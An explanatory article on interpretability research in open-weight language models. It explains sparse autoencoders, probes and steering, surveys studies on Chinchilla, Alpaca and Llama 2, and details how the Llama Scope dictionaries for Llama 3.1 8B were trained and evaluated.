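# Interpretability research on Llama, Qwen and other large open-weight models

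## What is an open-weight model, and what can a researcher see inside one?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the program on a very large body of text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training text. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

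Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such a model between input and output. They try to work out which of the numbers it computes correspond to recognisable concepts, and how those numbers lead to the next word. They need the weights so that they can run the model themselves, because the intermediate numbers exist only on the machine that runs it.

### One sentence through a model

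Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, has about 8 billion parameters arranged in 32 layers. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This text has five tokens, one per word, plus a marker that opens every text. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, in a table it learned during training.

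The five vectors then pass through the layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information between positions, so the vector at "is" can take in information from "capital" and "France". A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After layer 32, the program converts the vector at "is" into a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. " Paris" gets a high score, the program appends it to the text, and the computation starts again with six tokens.

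An activation is the vector that a model computes for a given token at a given layer. The short sentence about France produces 160 activations in the residual stream alone (5 tokens times 32 layers), or about 655,000 numbers. Anyone who runs the model can see all of these numbers, but none has a label. The model completes the same sentence about Spain differently, so the numbers must differ in some way that reflects the country. The hard part is finding where that difference is and what form it takes.

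Many of the largest downloadable models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single MLP in a layer with many parallel sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes a recent one from the French company Mistral. It has about one trillion parameters, but only about 52 billion are active at each step, because the model uses four of its 128 experts plus one that all tokens share. Each token still has one residual stream, so the methods below also apply to these models.

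### Reading, changing and retraining

A researcher with the weights can run any text through the model and save its activations, the vectors computed at each layer. They can also pause the computation at some layer, replace a vector and let the remaining layers run. If replacing the vector at "France" with the vector at "Spain" from another run changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Madrid", then that vector carried the information about which country was meant. Reading activations alone cannot establish this, because an activation can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. The researcher can also retrain the model on new text, which changes the weights, for instance to plant a known behaviour and test whether an interpretability tool finds it.

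A text-only interface permits none of these in full. The user sends prompts and receives text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens, while the activations stay on the vendor's servers. Some vendors sell retraining as a service, but the customer sends examples and gets access to the altered model, not its weights, and the vendor decides which methods and data it will accept.

An interface that exposes a model's internals is available only as long as its operator keeps it running. In September 2024 Goodfire, the interpretability company that published *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, launched a web page where visitors could adjust the internal features of Llama 3 8B. By February 2026 Goodfire had retired both the page and its programming interface. Anyone with a copy of the Llama weights could still run such experiments on their own hardware.

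### What a sparse autoencoder is for

The 4,096 numbers in an activation do not usually stand for one concept each. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of interpretability tools for Llama 3.1 8B, is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept, and the length along that direction gives the strength of the concept. The hypothesis also holds that only a few features are present at any one time, but that there are more features in total than the activation has dimensions.

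In a toy example of how this can work, an activation has only two numbers, so it is a point on a plane, and it represents three concepts whose directions point away from the centre at 120 degrees to each other. If one concept is present at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values leaves the right concept. If two concepts are present, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two remain at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, they cancel to zero and none can be recovered. The packing therefore works as long as few concepts occur together. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

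A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It takes an activation x and computes a much longer list of feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix and b a vector, both learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, as in the toy case. A second matrix D and vector c then rebuild the activation from the features:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all four so as to make this loss small over many millions of activations:

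L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active features, but a count changes in whole-number jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The plain SAE therefore penalises the sum of the features' strengths. This pushes all strengths down. The penalty is also the same for one feature at strength 1 as for two duplicates at strength 0.5, which is how Goodfire explains the near-identical "echo" features in its own SAE. Later variants such as TopK and JumpReLU control the count more directly.

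An SAE's expansion factor is the number of features divided by the length of the activation. The smaller dictionaries of He and colleagues have a factor of 8, which gives 32,768 features for 4,096 dimensions. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. With 32,768 features, an L0 of 50 means that the SAE uses about 0.15 per cent of its dictionary on an average token. Researchers test how much the reconstruction loses by replacing x with x̂ inside the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. He and colleagues also trained transcoders, which have the same form as SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so they can replace the MLP.

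An SAE produces numbered features without names. To label them, Goodfire collected passages on which each feature was active and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, what the passages had in common. These labels are guesses, and some were poor. Many of the most influential features were active on punctuation or on the special markers that structure a conversation. Claude tended to describe these features as being about the punctuation or marker itself, and missed what they represented about the surrounding text.

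### Probes and steering

Often a researcher already knows which concept to look for. A linear probe is then cheaper than an SAE. The researcher gathers activations from texts with and without some property, say sentences about France and sentences about other countries, and trains a simple classifier on them:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation (the x of the SAE), w is a direction, b is a threshold term and σ converts the result into a probability. As He and colleagues point out, linear probing and the SAE both assume that concepts correspond to directions. But a probe needs labelled examples and detects only the concept the researcher trained it to find. It also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

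Steering tests for use. The researcher adds a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The direction d may come from a probe, from the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, or from a column of an SAE's matrix D. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. If adding a "France" direction makes the model bring up France in unrelated answers, the direction has a causal effect on the output and isn't merely correlated with the topic.

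Goodfire's method looks more elaborate but reduces to this formula. It splits the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and a remainder, x = x̂ + ε, changes one feature's strength by α, rebuilds the activation, and adds ε back unchanged. The result is x + αd, where d is that feature's column of D. Turning a feature up normally worked with a single edit, but suppressing a behaviour often took edits to several features at once. Some features had little effect although they looked much like others that worked reliably. Goodfire suspects that a feature's direction may be spread over several layers, so that an edit at one layer changes only part of it.

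### Base, instruct, reasoning and distilled models

Most families of open-weight models come in several versions. A base model has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to continue ordinary text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more quiz questions. An instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it answers "Paris". A reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of thought before its answer, usually through reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical order of stages: pretraining, a middle phase of training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

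Some developers release a separate reasoning model, while others make reasoning a setting within one model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes separate Base, Instruct and Think versions of its Olmo 3 model (VentureBeat, *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*). In Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the user turns thinking on with a setting in the prompt. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improves the 8B model's mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points. When the versions have separate weights, a difference in their activations on the same sentence comes from training, but when both modes share the same weights, it can come only from the prompt.

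A distilled model is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one. The names of these models can be misleading. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek published alongside R1 in January 2025, is a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on text that R1 generated. It has Llama's architecture and none of R1's weights, so a finding about its activations may not apply to R1.

An SAE is specific to the model version whose activations it was trained on. Goodfire trained an SAE on the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, using real chat conversations, after finding that features from a non-chat model or from web text did not transfer as well to chat. It conjectures that this is because many features that affect chat behaviour are active on the conversation markers, which ordinary web text does not contain.

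### Grades of release

Developers of "open" models release very different amounts of material. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small model with 3 billion parameters, contrasts open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen with OLMo and SmolLM, whose developers also publish data recipes and training code. It argues that without these, outsiders cannot reproduce a model and struggle to check whether test questions leaked into its training text.

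The most detailed published scheme is *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) from LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final parameters, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and data. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I adds the datasets themselves, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The specification only recommends checkpoints for the lower classes.

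| What the developer publishes | Current example | Nearest MOF class | What a researcher can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interface only | Anthropic's Claude | None | Text output |
| Weights, without data or checkpoints | Mistral Large 4 | III, licence permitting | Activations and weights of the finished model |
| Weights, data, code and checkpoints | Apertus 1.5 | I | The finished model and its development |

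Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that do not offer their models for download. That holds for their leading models, though OpenAI published the weights of two smaller ones, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Mistral Large 4 is a weight-only release, available since 29 October 2026. Its licence limits some commercial uses, which probably keeps it out of Class III.

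Apertus 1.5 is fully open. Xu and colleagues publish its weights, training code and intermediate checkpoints, along with a list of openly available datasets. They also release a separate copy of the model after each main stage of training, so a researcher can run the same sentence through the base model and each later version and see where an activation changes. Fully open models now come in very different sizes. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon (no relation to Kimi K2), whose largest model has 375 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for researchers with modest hardware.

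The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses a different standard in its 2024 *Open Source AI Definition*. It requires the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, and checkpoints appear only as an example of what the parameters might include. A model could therefore meet the definition even if researchers cannot look up a particular training document or observe a feature forming during training. The organisation's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* describes a trial run in which volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo and three other models and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. The organisation says these results are not certifications.

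Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases on how much their developers disclosed about pretraining, using 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19, and the 14 whose developers also shared data and code averaged 16.07. Part of that gap is built in, because sharing data and code puts a release in the higher group and also earns it points. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 came with an adequate statement of how much text the developer used, but none came with an adequate breakdown by subject area or with the training code.

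Llama 3.1 scored 8, Qwen 3 scored 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 3, while Pythia and OLMo 3 each scored 17. Later releases do not reliably improve on earlier ones. For example, Meta listed its data sources and how heavily it sampled each in its report on the first Llama, but its report on Llama 3.1 has no such breakdown.

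## How did interpretability move from small models to Llama and its successors?

Before 2023, the most detailed explanations of how language models work came from very small models. Researchers used circuit analysis, which means finding the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour and working out what each part does. One early study examined networks with two layers and no MLPs. Another, from 2022, traced how a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 completes a sentence like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same methods on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as that GPT-2.

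### A circuit in Chinchilla

Researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. This behaviour needed a large model. Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while a 7B version scored 26 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 7B model reached 32 per cent when scored on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it apparently had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its label.

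The attention step in each of Chinchilla's 80 layers consists of 64 parallel units called heads. Every head and every MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When they ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of those 45 parts with their outputs from a different question, the model mostly gave the answer to the other question. This is causal evidence that those parts carry the choice of letter.

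Lieberum and colleagues had more trouble establishing how the heads do this. Some attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that label's score. The researchers suspected that these heads search for something like "the Nth item in a list", in which case they should work equally well with other labels. But when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, a simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The researchers call their explanation partial and their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

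Nobody outside DeepMind could look into the contradictions because the company had not released Chinchilla. Even the authors needed colleagues' help to adapt DeepMind's internal software.

### LLaMA gets out

When the Chinchilla study appeared in July 2023, a model of similar strength was already circulating. In February, Meta had announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). The largest trailed Chinchilla by a few points on MMLU but was competitive with it, which no earlier downloadable model of this size had been, including OPT and BLOOM. The 13B version ran on a single graphics processor, so a university lab could use it.

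Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand how and why large models work. But Meta approved applicants for LLaMA case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within weeks somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence.

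### Does Alpaca check the price twice?

One of the first detailed studies used Alpaca, a model that a Stanford group made by training LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave Alpaca a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and told it to answer "yes" if a given price fell inside the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Several simple programs could solve this task, and the researchers wanted to know which one the model uses.

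They wrote down four candidate algorithms:

- check whether the price is above the lower limit, and keep the result as a yes/no variable
- make that check and a matching one for the upper limit, and keep both results
- compute the midpoint of the range and compare the price's distance from it with half the range's width
- store the whole range as one item and test the price against it

All four give the same answers, so the model's output alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ in what happens when researchers copy an intermediate value from one run into another. Suppose run A asks about a price of 2.00 and a range of 4.00 to 8.00, and run B about a price of 7.00 and a range of 1.00 to 5.00. The right answer is "no" in both, because A's price is too low and B's is too high. But if Alpaca stores "above the lower limit" as a separate value, copying that value from B into A should produce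 "yes", since A's price is already below the upper limit. Copying the whole activation would be a much less precise test, because it would also transfer everything else about run B.

To make such a swap, the researcher has to know where in the 4,096 numbers of an activation the value sits, and it may be spread over many of them. Wu and colleagues had a computer search for it. The swap is

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh₁ + m ∘ Rh₂]

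where h₁ is the activation from run A and h₂ the one from run B. R is a rotation, which re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, m is a list of zeros and ones that marks which of those coordinates to copy, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The search adjusts R and m until the model's output after a swap matches what the candidate algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps where the two agree.

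The single check on the lower limit scored 0.90 and the pair of checks 0.86, about as high as Alpaca's own accuracy allows. These two candidates are compatible, since the pair contains the single check and adds another. The midpoint scored 0.70 and the stored range 0.72, but they are further behind than those scores suggest, because swaps with a random rotation already score about 0.6 for them and only about 0.5 for the other two. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the activation's dimensions. By around layer 10 of 32, the model had stored the result of the checks a token or two after the price, and it later copied that result to the end of the prompt.

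A search with 16.8 million adjustable parameters can find meaningless patterns. When Wu and colleagues ran it on a LLaMA with random weights, which cannot do the task, it reached up to 69 per cent agreement, compared with 66 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. The search could also find a part of the activation that pushed the random model towards the words "dog" and "give". Alpaca's result, however, carried over to new conditions. A rotation learned with one price range scored 0.95 on another, and the score was 0.83 after adding irrelevant text or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The random model scored zero on all of these checks.

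This is strong causal evidence that Alpaca represents and uses the result of at least one boundary check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out an algorithm nobody proposed. The method also needs a task simple enough for a person to list the candidate algorithms.

### Maps and dates in Llama 2

Other researchers studied what a model knows, which does not require a guess about its algorithm. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for geographic and historical knowledge in the base models of Llama 2. They ran tens of thousands of names, such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra", through the models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude for places, and a date for people, works and headlines.

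The table gives R² on names the probe had not seen in training. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe predicts | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
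| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rises with model size in every row, most for the obscure New York locations and the headlines. Some of the gain may come from the probe, which has 8,192 inputs for the 70B model and 4,096 for the 7B model. Within each model, accuracy climbed through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer did hardly any better, which suggests that the models represent the information linearly. The wording of the prompt had little effect, but putting ten random tokens before a name made the predictions clearly worse.

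These scores could arise without any map inside the model. If Llama 2 had only features such as "is in France" and "is in Peru", the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training data and place every town at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on places in that country. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better, the 70B model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They considered this weak evidence that the model has learned real spatial features, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional yes/no features could produce the same result.

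All of this evidence is correlational, like any result from probes alone. The only interventions were small and used the 7B model. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity followed place or date, then fixed one of the date neurons at various values while the model completed a sentence of the form "... was written in 19". This changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. Nine other neurons from the same layer served as a comparison. Switching off a place neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about Mount Etna. At least a few neurons in the 7B model therefore affect what it writes about dates and places, but whether the 70B model uses the much better map that the probes recovered from it remained untested.

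### Does Llama 2 pass through English?

Almost 90 per cent of Llama 2's training text was English and only 0.13 per cent was Chinese, yet the model can translate between French and Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether it does this by going through English. They used the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, converting a vector into token scores, and applies it to vectors from earlier layers.

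Their prompts showed four French words with Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur". They chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so that they could read off the probability of each at every layer. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, neither word had any noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. The English word, "flower", dominated from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word dominated only in the last ten layers. The pattern was the same in the 7B and 13B models, and with German, French and Russian as target languages.

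Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold something like the concept of a flower, rather than an English translation, and that the English word is the nearest token because the training data contained so much English. To support this, they measured how closely the vectors line up with the vocabulary. In the middle layers, the alignment was about 20 per cent of the level for a typical token, and it rose sharply only when Chinese became more probable than English. Most of the vector at that stage therefore holds information that the logit lens cannot show. When the task was simply to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese word gained probability at least as early as the English one, which is further evidence against a required translation step.

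The evidence is again correlational, because the researchers read the model's intermediate states but did not change them. To show that the English-like state matters for the translation, they would have to replace it, say with the state for "mountain", and see whether the Chinese output changes to match. The two interpretations also predict nearly the same curves under the logit lens, so more such measurements would not settle the question.

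### Large dictionaries for closed models

In each of these studies, the researchers had to choose in advance what to look for, whether a boundary check, a coordinate or a pair of words. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers start without that choice, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggested them as a next step. Until 2024 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a model that people use every day.

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, reported that SAEs also worked on a large model. The team trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, including features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for sycophantic praise. They also steered the model with these features, and when they fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is causal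 evidence for what that one feature means, but it does not show that the millions of others mean what their labels suggest.

OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao and colleagues, which described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. The SAE used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, so outsiders could read about a feature but could not run new text through the model to see where the feature was active, or check whether a simpler probe would do the same job. OpenAI did release its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers had analyzed in 2022.

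Google DeepMind closed part of this gap at the end of July 2024 with Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Its lead author, Tom Lieberum, had also led the Chinchilla study. The collection covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. Most of the SAEs are for base models, with a smaller set for the 9B instruct model. Anyone could now download a model and its SAEs and repeat an experiment from start to finish.

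Few outside groups could have built Gemma Scope themselves. DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to train it, enough to fill roughly 20,000 one-terabyte disks. Because an SAE works only for the model it was trained on, Gemma Scope didn't help the many researchers who already worked with Llama. Llama Scope supplied SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that October.

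## What does Llama Scope contain, and how was it trained?

Llama Scope is a set of 256 sparse dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. He and colleagues, a team at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, published it in October 2024. It covers all 32 layers of the model, four places in each layer and two dictionary sizes, and 32 × 4 × 2 makes 256. The four places are:

- the residual stream at the end of the layer (R)
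- the output of the attention step (A)
- the output of the MLP (M)
- the MLP as a whole, with a transcoder in place of an SAE (TC)

The smaller dictionaries have 32,768 features (32K), 8 times the length of the activation, and the larger ones have 131,072 (128K), 32 times the length. Each name combines the layer, the position and this multiple, so L15R-8x is the smaller dictionary for the residual stream at layer 15. Layer numbers start at 0, so the L31R dictionaries are for the residual stream at the last layer.

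Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's for GPT-4 each covered a single layer. Researchers could use them to see which concepts were present in that layer, but not to trace how the model built those concepts in earlier layers. Tracing requires dictionaries at many places in the same model, so He and colleagues trained the whole grid.

### Preparing the activations

The training text came from SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. Zhengfu He and colleagues sampled these sources in their original proportions, cut each document to 1,024 tokens and ran the text through Llama. They left out the activations at the beginning-of-text and end-of-text tokens.

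Storage is the main obstacle at this stage. A token of text takes 2 bytes, but its activation at one place in the model takes 8,192 bytes (4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each). He and colleagues estimate that saving the activations in advance would require about 2 terabytes of disk space and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second. They instead generated activations during SAE training. Llama fills a buffer, the SAE trains on half of it in random order, and Llama refills it. The random order matters because activations from the same document are similar, and the SAE trains poorly on long runs of similar examples.

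With this method, a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, can train an SAE on a model of this size. The drawback is that training another SAE with a different dictionary size at the same place in the model requires running the same text through Llama again.

The length of the activation vectors varies from place to place in the model, so a learning rate that suits one place may be wrong for another. He and colleagues therefore multiply every activation at a given place by a constant:

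S = √D / E‖x‖

Here D is the number of dimensions, 4,096, and E‖x‖ is the average length of the activations at that place. Multiplying by S makes the average length √4,096 = 64 everywhere. S is the same for all tokens, so the activations' relative lengths don't change. A transcoder needs two such constants, one for the MLP's input and one for its output. After training, He and colleagues fold the constants into the weights, so users can feed in Llama's activations without rescaling them.

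### The TopK rule

The TopK rule, which He and colleagues took from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, sets the number of active features directly:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the K largest values, otherwise 0

The loss is then just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², with no penalty coefficient λ to tune. Llama Scope uses K = 50.

He and colleagues changed the ranking. Feature i adds the vector zᵢDᵢ to the reconstruction, where Dᵢ is its column in the matrix D, so its contribution depends on the length of the column as well as on z. OpenAI's version resets every column to length 1 after each training step, and then z alone gives the right order. He and colleagues let the lengths vary and rank the features by

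sᵢ = zᵢ · ‖Dᵢ‖

For example, a feature with z = 2 and a column of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1. It ranks below a feature with z = 1.5 and a column of length 1, although its z is higher.

He and colleagues made the change because of the optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Researchers who reset the columns usually also remove the part of the gradient that would lengthen them, and He and colleagues suspect that this adds noise to Adam's averages. Their test was inconclusive because the version with reset columns explained at least 0.05 less of the variance, a gap so large that they suspect a bug in their implementation of it.

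Llama Scope also lowers K gradually during training, from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10 per cent of the steps. Features outside the top K receive no gradient, so starting at K = 50 would give features with weak initial values little chance to improve. In a run without the gradual reduction, some features did not become active until about a third of the way through, while with it almost all features were in use throughout. Both runs ended at the same reconstruction error, so the gradual reduction made training faster but did not produce a better dictionary.

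### From a ranking to a threshold

TopK has an awkward side effect for anyone who studies a single feature. Whether the feature is active depends on its competitors. If 50 other features happen to be stronger on some token, it drops to zero even though its own value is high. He and colleagues therefore replaced the ranking after training with a threshold θ:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θ, otherwise 0

Llama Scope uses a JumpReLU activation function and sets its threshold θ so that an average of 50 features are active per token, though the number varies by token. With this function, each feature depends only on the activation x.

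A single threshold for all features makes sense only if their strengths are on the same scale. To put them on one, He and colleagues first gave every column length 1 and moved the old length into the encoder:

Dᵢ ← Dᵢ / ‖Dᵢ‖,  Wᵢ ← ‖Dᵢ‖ · Wᵢ,  bᵢ ← ‖Dᵢ‖ · bᵢ

The reconstruction stays the same, and each feature's strength now equals the length of the vector it adds. Switching to a threshold hardly changed reconstruction quality at any layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU, but each of its features has its own threshold, learned along with the weights.

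### Counting the weights

Almost all of a dictionary's weights are in its two matrices. In a small dictionary, each matrix has 32,768 × 4,096 entries, or about 134 million, so the two together have about 268 million. A large dictionary has four times as many, about 1.07 billion. Llama Scope has 128 dictionaries of each size, which gives it about 172 billion weights, roughly 21 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

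Neuronpedia's *4-llamascope-res-32k*, a page on a public website for browsing features, lists one of the dictionaries in a format that takes 2 bytes per weight. At that rate the sizes are:

| | 32K features | 128K features |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 0.54 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Residual stream, all 32 layers | 17 GB | 69 GB |
| All four places, all 32 layers | 69 GB | 275 GB |

Llama takes up about 16 GB in the same format, so the model and one large dictionary fit together on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The full suite is 344 GB, too large for any single card in common use, but few experiments need all of it. The files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in a separate folder for each layer, so a user can download just one folder. Llama Scope has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

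To find the active features, the program has to multiply the activation by the whole matrix W. This takes about 134 million multiplications per token for a small dictionary and 537 million for a large one, compared with roughly 8 billion for Llama itself. A small dictionary therefore adds about 2 per cent to the computation and a large one about 7 per cent, but running the large residual-stream dictionaries at all 32 layers would take about twice as much computation as the model. Rebuilding the activation afterwards takes little computation because it uses only about 50 columns of D.

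Neuronpedia hosts a searchable browser for the features that He and colleagues trained, so readers can see what a feature responds to without downloading anything.

### How much of Llama the dictionaries preserve

He et al. tested the SAEs on 50 million held-out tokens. At layers 7, 15 and 23, they compared TopK SAEs with plain ones trained under the same conditions. The TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations as well or better with 50 active features per token, while the plain ones used up to about 150. The researchers suggest this is because TopK does not shrink feature strengths and drops the many weak activations that a plain SAE keeps. SAEs with 128K features also reconstructed the activations better than those with 32K at the same number of active features per token (L0).

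Their first measure of quality is explained variance, which they define as

EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

The usual definition divides by the squared distance of x from the average activation. This formula divides by the squared length of x, so an SAE gets credit for reproducing the average, which is the same for every token. If the average accounted for 40 per cent of the squared length, an SAE that returned it for every token would score 0.4 without distinguishing between tokens. An SAE with a score of 0.7 would leave 0.3 unexplained out of the 0.6 that varies, so the usual formula would give it 0.5. He and colleagues do not report how large the average is, so readers cannot convert their figures from the paper alone. The choice of formula does not affect the ranking of SAEs at the same place in the model, but it makes comparisons between layers or with other suites less reliable.

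The second measure is how much the loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. He and colleagues published these results as plots, so the ranges in the table are approximate. Each range covers plain and TopK dictionaries of both sizes.

| Residual stream at layer | Explained variance | Added loss |
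|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 |
| 15 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.16–0.28 |
| 23 | 0.68–0.76 | 0.30–0.54 |

For the large TopK dictionary at layer 15, the added loss is 0.162, which means the probability of the correct token falls by about 15 per cent on a typical token. At layer 23 the fall is between 26 and 42 per cent. The damage to Llama's predictions is roughly three times as large at layer 23 as at layer 7, even though explained variance is, if anything, slightly higher at layer 23. A dictionary can therefore reproduce most of an activation and still miss parts that later layers use.

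Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, argues in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (2024) that even a small added loss can matter. A model's loss falls very slowly as its developer uses more computing power for training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. It is therefore hard to know how much of the model's ability an SAE has captured.

He and colleagues write that the residual-stream dictionaries generally beat those for the other three places on all the measures, but their plots don't support this for added loss. Replacing the residual stream adds between about 0.05 and 2, depending on the layer, while replacing an attention output adds at most about 0.01. This is expected because the residual stream carries the results of all earlier layers and an attention output is only one addition to it. Added loss is a fair way to compare two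 dictionaries for the same place, but it isn't much help in judging which place is easier to decompose.

### How many features make sense?

He and colleagues evaluated 768 features, drawing 128 at random from the small residual-stream dictionary at each of layers 7, 15 and 23 and 128 from each matching plain SAE. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o the 20 passages on which each feature was most active and asked it to describe the feature and score it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). TopK and plain features scored about the same. About 10 per cent of the features were rated uninterpretable, both by GPT-4o and in the researchers' manual check of a subset.

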